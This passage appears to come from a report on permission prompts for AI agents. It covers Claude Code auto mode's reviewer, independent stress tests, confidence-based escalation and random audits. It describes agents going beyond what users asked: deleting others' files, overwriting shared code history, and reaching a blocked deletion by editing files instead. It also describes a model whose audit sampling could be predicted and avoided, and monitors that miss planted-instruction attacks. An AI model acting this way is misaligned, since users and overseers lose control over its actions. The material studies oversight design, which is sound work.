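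This happens in two stages. First, the model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model checks again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

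Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of which go beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone would block about nine of the ten, along with 84 good actions. Both stages together would block about eight, along with four good ones. Adding the second stage therefore lets through one more unwanted action but avoids 80 mistaken blocks.

The 17% is a rough figure based on about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, the reviewer took one user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

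When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if the agent is running unattended. Users can keep a prompt for anything they want to decide themselves, because their "ask" and "deny" rules take effect before the action reaches the reviewer, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

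People therefore see very few prompts in auto mode, and those they see after repeated blocks are much more likely to concern something harmful. In the example above, about eight of the twelve blocked actions should have been blocked. If people miss harmful actions partly because few prompts concern them, this should help, though nobody has published catch rates for these prompts.

### Later changes and wider use

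Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and made it available to all Claude Code users on July 10. In August, auto mode became the default only in Claude Code. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so the design now reaches well beyond programmers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a code repository can't switch a session to auto mode through its own settings file, which matters for anyone who downloads code from strangers.

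Several changes since launch give the reviewer facts about the stakes that the text of a command leaves out. These include whether a repository is public or private when the agent is about to send code there, and what unsaved work a command could discard. Sending secrets or code to outsiders has also become a "hard deny", which the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asked for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

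Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the repository and the rules for handling data, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

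Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all of the protection came from the models rather than from auto mode.

### Independent stress tests

The hardest independent test so far is AmPermBench, whose 128 tasks involve cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up files and branches. Each request makes the goal clear but leaves open which targets the agent may touch or how much risk is acceptable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports results from April 2026, in which the agent took 253 actions that changed something and auto mode let through 81% of those that went too far.

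One cause was that the reviewer never saw the second tier, edits to project files, which made up about 37% of the actions. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. But even among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the good ones. The researchers say their workload is fundamentally different from Anthropic's, so they don't regard the results as contradicting its 17%.

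In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of three products.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 19 of 52 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 | 12 of 116 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 15 of 49 |

Claude Code blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.2, meaning its reviewer could barely tell the two apart. Anthropic's own error rates of 17% and 0.4% would give a d′ of about 3.6.

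The gap is so large mainly because the reviewers didn't have the information they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. A careful human colleague might ask whose files to delete, but a reviewer that can only allow or block the action has to guess.

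Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. When Claude Code's reviewer judged the same actions again, its misses fell from 67% to 8% and its wrong blocks from 42% to 2%. When the three products ran all 128 tasks again with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. For this kind of mistake, one question at the start of a job ("Only your own files?") could do more good than a prompt before every deletion. However, the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, and a real user may not think of the right limits in advance.

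In auto mode, Anthropic hides tool results from the reviewer. Yang and colleagues tested ten model configurations on job cancellations, where the command often contains only a number. Even with the limits spelled out, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see earlier results, but only 4% when they could. Anthropic had already acknowledged that hiding results had a drawback, which it accepted to protect against planted instructions.

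Codex rates both authorisation and risk, and combining the two can let a poorly authorised action through when the stakes look low. When the limits were spelled out, its reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

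An explicit request can lead an agent to skip confirmation even when the stakes are high. *Ajar* (2026), which compares several defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's own message contained the instruction to make it. This is reasonable if users mean what they type, but it offers less protection to someone who pastes in instructions from a web page without reading them closely.

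### Severity tiers in hospitals

None of this shows that people pay more attention when prompts are fewer and more serious. The closest evidence comes from hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a year of records, from February 2004 to February 2005, at two academic medical centers that used the same service to detect interactions. At one, the way an alert appeared depended on its severity, and doctors couldn't override the most severe alerts. The other center didn't distinguish alerts by severity.

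| | Tiered alerts | Untiered alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure doctors' attention, because the hard stop gave them no choice. The moderately severe alerts are more informative, since doctors at both centers could override them, and those at the tiered center accepted them almost three times as often. The presentation slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* suggests that doctors at the tiered center were less fatigued because fewer alerts interrupted them.

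That may be right, but a severity label also gives a doctor useful information, which could raise acceptance even among people who had never seen an alert before. With only two centers, other differences between them, such as the staff, the patients or the layout of the ordering screen, could also have affected the result, and the large sample of 71,350 alerts doesn't rule that out. Paterno and colleagues also measured how often doctors accepted alerts, not how often they were right to accept them. The study makes it more plausible that tiering protects attention, but doesn't establish it.

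### When the estimate is wrong

If an agent asks only when the stakes are high, an action that the software underrates goes ahead without a prompt, and even specialists disagree about severity. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* ran the same 130 prescriptions through three drug databases. One classed 45% of the interactions it found as major, and another only 5.5%. Ratings for agents' tools are also unsettled. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the registry's ratings, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, he agreed with 75, rated 67 tools higher and rated six lower.

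An action's reversibility can also change after it is taken. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the original copy. This removed the program's change, but it also erased the other person's work every time. A method that merged the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for someone to resolve when they were on the same line.

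An agent can make an action safer instead of estimating its stakes more precisely. If it saves a private copy of a file before changing it, an R4 action can become an R1 action, which doesn't require asking. In the recorded runs, 15 of 59 additions to files could be downgraded this way, and the researchers could restore every file exactly. But 14 of the 15 were in runs where someone had planted malicious instructions. In those runs, the user would have lost a prompt that might have alerted her to an attack, even though the file itself was safe.

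The other common answer is to rate an action high whenever there is doubt. That prevents silent failures at the price of more prompts.

### Harm in small steps

Suppose the shop owner lets her assistant make payments of up to $50 each without asking. Forty payments of $45 come to $1,800, about as much as the printer's invoice, and she never sees a prompt. A limit on total spending solves this, and the "agreed budget" in class R2 is such a limit. A designer could also show the running total in each prompt.

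Some actions are harmless separately but can do harm together. For example, an agent that reads the customer list and then opens a web page can leak the list. To catch this, the software has to keep track of what the agent has done. Auto mode's reviewer does so to some extent. It treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer checks what the program does. It doesn't check edits to project files until an action in the third tier uses them.

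Session tracking also increases the number of prompts. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, it added a net nine prompts in benign runs. These prompts rose from 34 to 47 in the simulated workplace chat system, where session tracking caught all 11 of the additional attacks, and fell by four in another set of office tasks.

### Silence as a sign of safety

A user who sees prompts only for serious actions may conclude that everything else is safe. How right she is depends on s. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and the agent follows the high-severity rule from the replay, which asked about 9 of the 29 attack actions and 12% of benign calls. An action that runs without a prompt still has about a 0.8% chance of being harmful, which is barely below the 1% rate for all actions. If the lack of prompts led her to stop checking the finished work, she would be in more danger than before.

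Under Waghmare and Sufi's policy for R1 actions, the agent acts and then notifies the user, so she knows what happened and has a chance to undo it. But in Vance and colleagues' experiments, people who had dismissed many notifications also paid less attention to warnings that looked like them. Reports of routine edits should therefore look nothing like requests for permission. They could be, for example, a list that the user can read when the job is done.

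### When too much counts as serious

A top tier of alerts loses its value if it includes too many. At a Belgian hospital group, prescribing software produced 38,409 "very severe" drug alerts in two years, fewer than one for every hundred prescriptions. Doctors overrode 88% of them, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Alerts about combining two kinds of blood thinner made up 44% of the total, and doctors overrode 92% of those. Some of the overrides were probably correct, for example when a patient was changing from one drug to the other. But the unnecessary alerts had the same "very severe" label as the ones that mattered.

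The same could easily happen with agents' tools. A developer gets the blame if a tool does damage without asking, but faces very little consequence for an unnecessary prompt. Cautious reviewers also increase the number of prompts. Of the 148 tools that Sufi reviewed, 83 would require a prompt under the original ratings and 117 under his own. Rating every doubtful action high is the obvious protection against misjudged stakes, but it gradually leads back to uniform prompting.

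Designers can resist this by limiting how many kinds of action go in the top tier. If users approve one type of prompt almost every time, someone should check a sample of the approved actions. If nearly all of them were harmless, the rule that triggers the prompt should be narrower, or the action should move to a lower tier. If many were harmful, users are failing to catch them, and a hard stop may be better than a prompt.

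## Asking only when the agent is unsure

Under a stakes rule, the agent asks about every serious action, including the many it has got right. The shop owner could approve the printer's invoice every month for years without finding an error. Confidence-graded prompting would spare her most of those prompts, but it protects her only if the agent's confidence drops when something is wrong.

### Where the number comes from

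The simplest way to get a confidence number is to ask the model to include one, such as "97%", with each action it proposes. This works with any model and takes almost no extra compute.

Token probabilities are a less direct measure of the agent's uncertainty. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If every digit of the printer's account number had a probability near 100%, the model was unlikely to write any other number. Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities.

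Developers can also run the same request several times and count how often the runs agree. If the assistant picks the same recipient in four runs out of five, its confidence is 80%. Or they can label past runs as successes or failures and train a separate program to predict which new runs will fail.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared all of these signals except the trained program on five models that used tools for tasks such as serving airline and telecom customers. They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

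| Source of the number | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One more call to the model | 0.69 |
| Agreement on which tools to use | Three more runs | 0.71 |

These averages are optimistic because they use the best-performing version of each method for each model and set of tasks. No method worked in every case, and token probabilities were especially inconsistent. For one model on telecom tasks, averaging them over all the steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first step gave 0.23, which means that failed runs usually had higher confidence than successful ones. Bouchard and Chauhan warn against relying on any of these signals as a safety gate without first testing it on the model and kind of task it will be used for.

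Agreement is also hard to use for confirmation prompts because the shop owner's assistant can't email the accountant three more times to see whether it would pick the same address. It could propose the next action several times without running it, but when the researchers tried this with one model on the airline tasks, the AUROC was at most 0.59.

### The threshold and what overconfidence does to it

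DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove which threshold is best when the agent's probabilities are accurate. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, c_l the cost of the person's labour if the agent escalates (hands the decision over), and c_w the cost of a wrong action. Acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average and escalating costs c_l, so the agent should escalate when

p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

This is the expected-loss rule from earlier, for a reviewer who never makes a mistake. Any other threshold does worse, because the agent would make the choice with the higher expected loss for every action that falls between the two thresholds.

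If a mistake does four times as much harm as asking, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − 1/4, or 75%. At 70% confidence, the expected harm from acting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times the harm from asking, so the agent should ask. At 80%, it is 0.8 times, so the agent should go ahead.

If the agent is overconfident by 15 percentage points, it still asks when its estimate is below 75%, but this now happens only when the true chance of being right is below 60%. It estimates 80% for an action with a 65% chance of being right and goes ahead without asking, at an average loss of 1.4 times the loss from asking. An agent that underestimates itself by 15 points asks whenever the true chance is below 90%, so it asks needlessly about actions between 75% and 90%. The expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction, according to a second theorem in the paper.

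A small bias in the agent's confidence does more harm when mistakes are serious. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 99%. An agent that overestimates that chance by five percentage points asks only when the true chance is below 94%. Just above 94%, acting is on average about six times as bad as asking.

### What eight models did with the choice

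DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how eight language models decide when to escalate. The models predicted the outcomes of real decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, or which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model could act on it or escalate the case to a person. The prompt included how often a simple rule had been right in similar cases, such as 91% of the time. By varying that figure, the researchers found the accuracy at which each model escalated half its cases, which they call its implicit threshold.

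The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it was always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. For example, GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

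The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loans and 27 points too high for one group of online comments. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate wouldn't correct errors in both directions.

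Two of the models received extra help. The table shows how often their choices matched the 75% rule when a mistake was weighted four times as heavily as escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before choosing | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that used the accuracy given in the hint to calculate the expected cost. It then made almost no mistakes, even about films, which weren't in its training examples.

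But the hint gave the model the probability it needed, and training had taught it only how to use a probability, not how to find one. Without the hint, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly using that wrong number. Its score fell to about 84% over a range of cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% at a ratio of 4.

All eight models are small or have since been replaced, so their thresholds matter little now. But the thresholds varied between models, which is a reason for developers to measure a new model's threshold before using it to decide when the agent should ask.

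### How well agents predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents built on three leading models of early 2026. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that the work was correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
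| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The estimates were much too high and barely distinguished good work from bad. Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than those made afterward, perhaps because seeing plausible code raises confidence, but the differences were within the margin of error. Asking during the work didn't help much either, because confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. It fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's.

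Newer models solve more tasks, which leaves less room for overconfidence. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, its average confidence can exceed its success rate by at most ten percentage points, but it may still be unable to identify which tasks it got wrong.

A confidence score can be useful even when it isn't an accurate probability. Suppose the shop owner's assistant reports 99%, 95% and 90% confidence in three actions whose true chances of being correct are 80%, 60% and 40%. The scores rank the actions correctly, so a designer who wants to show the owner only one can pick the one most likely to be wrong. But the formula fails because, with a threshold of 75%, the agent would ask about none of the actions when it should ask about two.

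Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate on all five sets of tasks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Its confidence at the end of a run still ranked successful runs above failed ones fairly well for online shopping (AUROC 0.86) and simulated household chores (0.85), but on copies of real websites the ranking was worse than guessing (0.42). Designers therefore have to test whether an agent's confidence separates successes from failures, as well as whether it matches the actual success rate.

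Some of the apparent skill at predicting failure comes from the length of the run. In the household tasks, failed runs were longer, so any score that falls with each extra step will predict failure. Matsnev multiplied the confidence of all the steps in a run and got an AUROC of 0.91. Random numbers multiplied in the same way got 0.92. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, similarly found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. In such tasks, a rule such as "ask after 20 steps" could work about as well as "ask when unsure" without needing a confidence score.

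Lin and colleagues also point out that accurate confidence in each step doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole task. If two steps each have a 90% chance of being right, the task succeeds 90% of the time when their errors always occur together and 80% of the time when they never do. Over ten such steps, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how the errors are related, and is 35% if they are independent.

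### Spacing checks over a longer job

Zhou and colleagues propose checkpoints for jobs in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The agent runs several steps, then asks the user to check the result. Their model is based on how eight people dealt with agents' mistakes in a preliminary study. The participants *confirmed* whether the result was what they wanted. If it wasn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the steps until they found the first wrong one, then *corrected* the agent, which had to *redo* the work from there. With more frequent checks, users spend more time confirming but have fewer steps to search after a mistake, and the agent has fewer to redo.

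The schedule comes from a calculation that works backwards from the end of the task. Suppose the user has verified everything up to some step. For each possible next checkpoint, the model adds up the expected time:

- the time the user needs to confirm the result;
- if every step was right, the shortest expected time for the rest of the task;
- if a step was wrong, the time to find it, correct it and redo the work, plus the shortest expected time from the last good step.

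It weights the possible outcomes, including every possible location of the first error, by their probabilities and chooses the checkpoint with the lowest total.

In the paper's example, a task has five steps with success probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The best schedule is to check after step 2, when the two riskiest steps are done, and again after step 5. By the paper's equation, the expected time is about 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These totals leave out the agent's first attempt at each step and the time to explain corrections. If the user finds at the first check that step 2 went wrong, the next check comes after step 3.

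Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents that were shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's schedule, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks, and seven preferred a single check at the end.

Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had none, and checks in the middle of those runs only take up time. More reliable agents would reduce the benefit further.

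The experiment also didn't test the agent's own confidence. The researchers gave every step in a task the same success rate, such as 87.5% for shopping, based on earlier runs. So the result supports spacing checks according to a known error rate. A schedule based on the inflated estimates from Kaddour and colleagues' agents would put the checks too far apart.

The model assumes that users recognise an error when they check. In the preliminary study, they missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel bookings where it was unclear what counted as an error, since a slightly more expensive hotel might have better transport. In the other three, people saw that the cooking game had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake. When a user misses an error at a checkpoint, the model treats all the earlier steps as correct and directs the user to look for the problem in later ones.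 In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed agents' steps also missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

These checkpoints also come after the agent has acted. That is fine for an image or a shopping cart, which the agent can redo, but too late for a payment. The researchers suggest that future versions could add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, no matter how reliable the agent is.

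### Mistakes the agent is sure about

The main objection to asking only when the agent is unsure is that the user is never asked about its confident mistakes. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of all confidence estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. If single actions followed the same pattern, an agent that asked only when its confidence was below 70% would ask about 38% of its mistakes. A user who caught 45% of those would stop about 17% of all mistakes, and even a user who caught every one would stop no more than 38%.

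A stronger model reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra and other models to choose the better of two answers and give a probability for each choice. GPT-6 had a confidence of 90% or more in 25% to 41% of its errors. If it had asked a person whenever its confidence was below 90%, the person would have seen 59% to 75% of its errors. These figures may not carry over to agents, whose work is harder to score than a choice between two texts.

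An agent whose probabilities are accurate still makes some mistakes when it is confident. In the earlier example of a hundred actions, the agent's 98% confidence in its payments was accurate, but with a 95% threshold it made them all without asking, including any that were wrong.

Calibration is also not enough if the agent's confidence scores don't separate good actions from bad ones. Suppose an agent has no idea which of its actions will fail. To be well calibrated, it has to report its average success rate for every action. If it asks whenever its confidence is below 75%, an agent that averages 35% will ask about everything, as it would under uniform prompting, and one that averages 95% will never ask.

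When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence estimates to match actual results, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to one. But the AUROC stayed at 0.58 because rescaling didn't change the order of the estimates.

### Confident, capable and unauthorised

An agent can be right that it will carry out an action correctly and still have no permission to do it. The shop owner's assistant may be 99% sure, and right, that it can delete the old customer list correctly, even though she only asked it to tidy the invoices. *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that label data, which may choose a plausible label that they had no authority to apply. In its tests, accuracy and authorisation varied independently, and it recommends measuring them separately.

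Matsnev has the agent give one number for its confidence in the next action and another for how incomplete the request is. The incompleteness score runs from 0 (only one possible reading) to 1 (critical details missing), and at 0.5 or above the agent has to ask the user what she meant. To test this, Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks, so that "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere".

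Agents with two numbers were better at deciding when to ask than agents with one, but results varied widely by model and task. In the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were justified. In the shopping tasks, it asked about only 11% of the incomplete requests, while GLM-4.7 asked about 83%. Most of GPT-5.1's shopping questions were about requests that were already complete.

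Reporting a second number also seemed to distract the agents. GPT-5.1 completed 32% of the ordinary website tasks when it reported one number and 19% when it reported two. Some of that gap could be chance, since each test had about 100 tasks. The average loss over all models and tasks was under two percentage points. Matsnev found that in some of the failed runs, the agent had spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do.

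Spotting incomplete requests doesn't prevent overreach. Even if "Tidy the invoices folder" is clear, the assistant may decide to delete the customer list because it looks out of date. To catch this, the software has to compare the action with what the user authorised, as auto mode's reviewer tries to do.

### Getting a better estimate

If an agent judges its own work poorly, a separate program can judge it instead. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a small program that converts the token probabilities from an agent's whole run into 48 measurements, such as how much the probabilities change between steps. The program uses these measurements to predict whether the run succeeded.

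On a set of very hard exam questions, the agents' stated confidence was off by 66 percentage points on average, and the program's by three. Most of that improvement came from lowering the confidence estimates, since the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. On graduate-level science questions, the AUROC rose more, from 0.59 to 0.71. The program did much worse on unfamiliar work. A version trained on simple factual questions was off by 30 points on the science questions, compared with 10 for a version trained on science. A shop would therefore need a program trained on jobs like its own, which requires hundreds of labelled runs that few shops have.

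Companies that make the same kind of decision very often are in a better position. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a trained predictor for content moderation, where a model decides which posts break the rules. The paper uses the same expected-cost rule to choose which of the model's decisions a person should review, and it estimates the cost of an error from the customers the company would lose.

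Another option is to ask a model to look for faults. When Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to find bugs before estimating the chance of success, the share of failed tasks with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. One of the failed tasks was a small code change, which an ordinary reviewer had given an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would discard the result. For GPT, estimates fell about equally for good and bad work, so rescaling the ordinary estimates would have worked as well. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more for bad work, but the difference could have been due to chance. The bug hunt cost more than twice as much as an ordinary review.

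Agents can also learn from the outcomes of past tasks. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence at each step and rewarded it according to whether the whole task succeeded. The usual reward was 1 minus the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of success. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average and stating 90% earns 0.67.

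In simulated household tasks, training cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to below 12, without reducing the success rate. The agent mostly learned to predict, from the first step, which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at telling whether a particular attempt was going well. Its predictions would be useful for warning users at the start of a job that it often gets such tasks wrong, but less useful for picking out the one bad payment in a routine batch. The main experiments used a model with seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the method does the same for a leading model.

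The threshold for asking also has to suit the kind of work. Li and colleagues studied a cheap judging model that passes uncertain cases to GPT-6. When they picked the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled examples, there was a 45% chance of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy. Choosing a more cautious threshold, to allow for the uncertainty in such a small sample, cut that chance to about 5%. On two new kinds of work, the cautious threshold matched GPT-6's accuracy, but only by sending it 74% of cases. If a person had to answer those cases instead, she would be asked almost as often as under uniform prompting.

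### Checking some confident actions at random

Recalibration requires data on how actions turned out. If the shop owner sees only the actions her assistant is unsure about, a mistake in the others may go unnoticed for months. A simple remedy is to also show her a small random sample of the actions it is sure about.

Random checks are good at revealing common problems. If a share f of confident actions is wrong, the chance of finding at least one mistake in n checks is

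1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether people understand the research that AI does for them. It calculates that if a quarter of cases fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 1% of confident actions are wrong, the shop owner would need 459 checks to have the same chance, even if she recognised every mistake. If she caught only 45% of them, she would need more than 1,000. A developer with thousands of users could collect that many checks in a day, but a single user could not.

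Random checks prevent little harm directly, since checking 1% of confident actions stops at most 1% of confident mistakes. They are useful for judging how far to trust the agent's confidence, and therefore where to set the threshold for asking.

The agent shouldn't choose the sample. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send about 1% of customer requests, chosen at random, to a person. Three picked far fewer than 1%, or almost none. GPT-6 Sol came close to 1%, but it chose requests by their IDs. In a new batch of 1,008 requests, it picked 17 of the 18 whose IDs were in the lowest 1% of the possible range and none of the other 990. Anyone who knew this and could choose their request's ID could avoid being checked.

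When the researchers added a random number to each request, all four models followed it almost perfectly, even though the prompt didn't explain its purpose. It is safest to have ordinary code draw the number for each action, so that neither the agent nor anyone sending it requests can predict or change it.

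## Direct comparisons of the rules

The catch rates given so far for each rule come from different people doing different work, so comparing them directly would be unfair. In a fair test, similar people would review the same actions, and the only difference would be when the agent asks. Two studies from 2026 come close. One is an experiment in which 113 people supervised the same assistant under three permission systems. The other is a simulation that compares ways of choosing which actions to check. Ting Yan ran the experiment and co-wrote the simulation paper.

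### Eighteen actions under three permission systems

In August 2026, Yan recruited US residents who didn't work in the software industry and paid each $10 for about 11 minutes. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day, from the morning's email to an airport trip and the evening's travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a $25 lounge pass, and reading private messages.

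All participants saw the same plain description of each action, with the amount, recipient or data involved. The groups differed in how the decisions were divided:

- **Approve everything** (34 people). The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review** (44 people). A model let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules** (35 people). Before the day began, participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fitted none of the four and ran automatically.

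Requiring approval for every action is uniform prompting. Model review only roughly approximates confidence-graded prompting. Participants were told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, but the model never gave a probability. It received the task and the proposed action and output "allow" or "escalate". The three required actions it escalated were booking a $35 ride, moving a promotional email to the trash and deleting a duplicate file, so its escalations may have reflected spending and deletion as much as uncertainty.

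The participants' own rules resemble stakes-graded prompting because they sort actions by consequence. But each rule covers a whole kind of action, so a $12 purchase is treated the same as a $1,200 one. No action in the simulated day cost more than $35, so the experiment also doesn't test the case that should suit stakes-graded prompting best, with a few very expensive actions among many cheap ones.

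| | Approve everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were for overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Share of overreach that led to a prompt | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent deciding, including rule-setting | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

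Uniform prompting blocked the most overreach, and letting people set their own rules blocked the least. The share of required actions that went ahead differed little between groups. It was 94.1% with uniform prompting, 96.9% with model review, and also high when people set their own rules.

### Whether fewer prompts led to better checking

The comparison between approving everything and model review is the best test of whether a shorter list of prompts makes people more careful. Both groups saw all seven cases of overreach, and the eight prompts that model review removed were all for actions that were fine. If people were more careful with the shorter list, the model-review group should have denied more overreach, but it denied slightly less, 53.9% compared with 59.6%.

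That difference could easily be chance. Judging by the margins of error Yan gives for the other comparisons, the true effect of model review could be from about 17 percentage points worse to about six points better. A modest improvement is possible, but a large one is unlikely under these conditions.

People spent longer on each prompt when there were fewer of them, about 12 seconds with model review and 8 seconds when they had to approve everything. This may not mean they checked more carefully, because the eight prompts that model review removed were for easy decisions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations. The remaining prompts would have taken longer on average anyway.

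A higher share of overreach among the prompts didn't help either, although the low-prevalence effect predicts it should. Overreach was already common in both groups, so a further increase may have had little benefit. Participants who knew the assistant was screening its own actions may also have trusted it more, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

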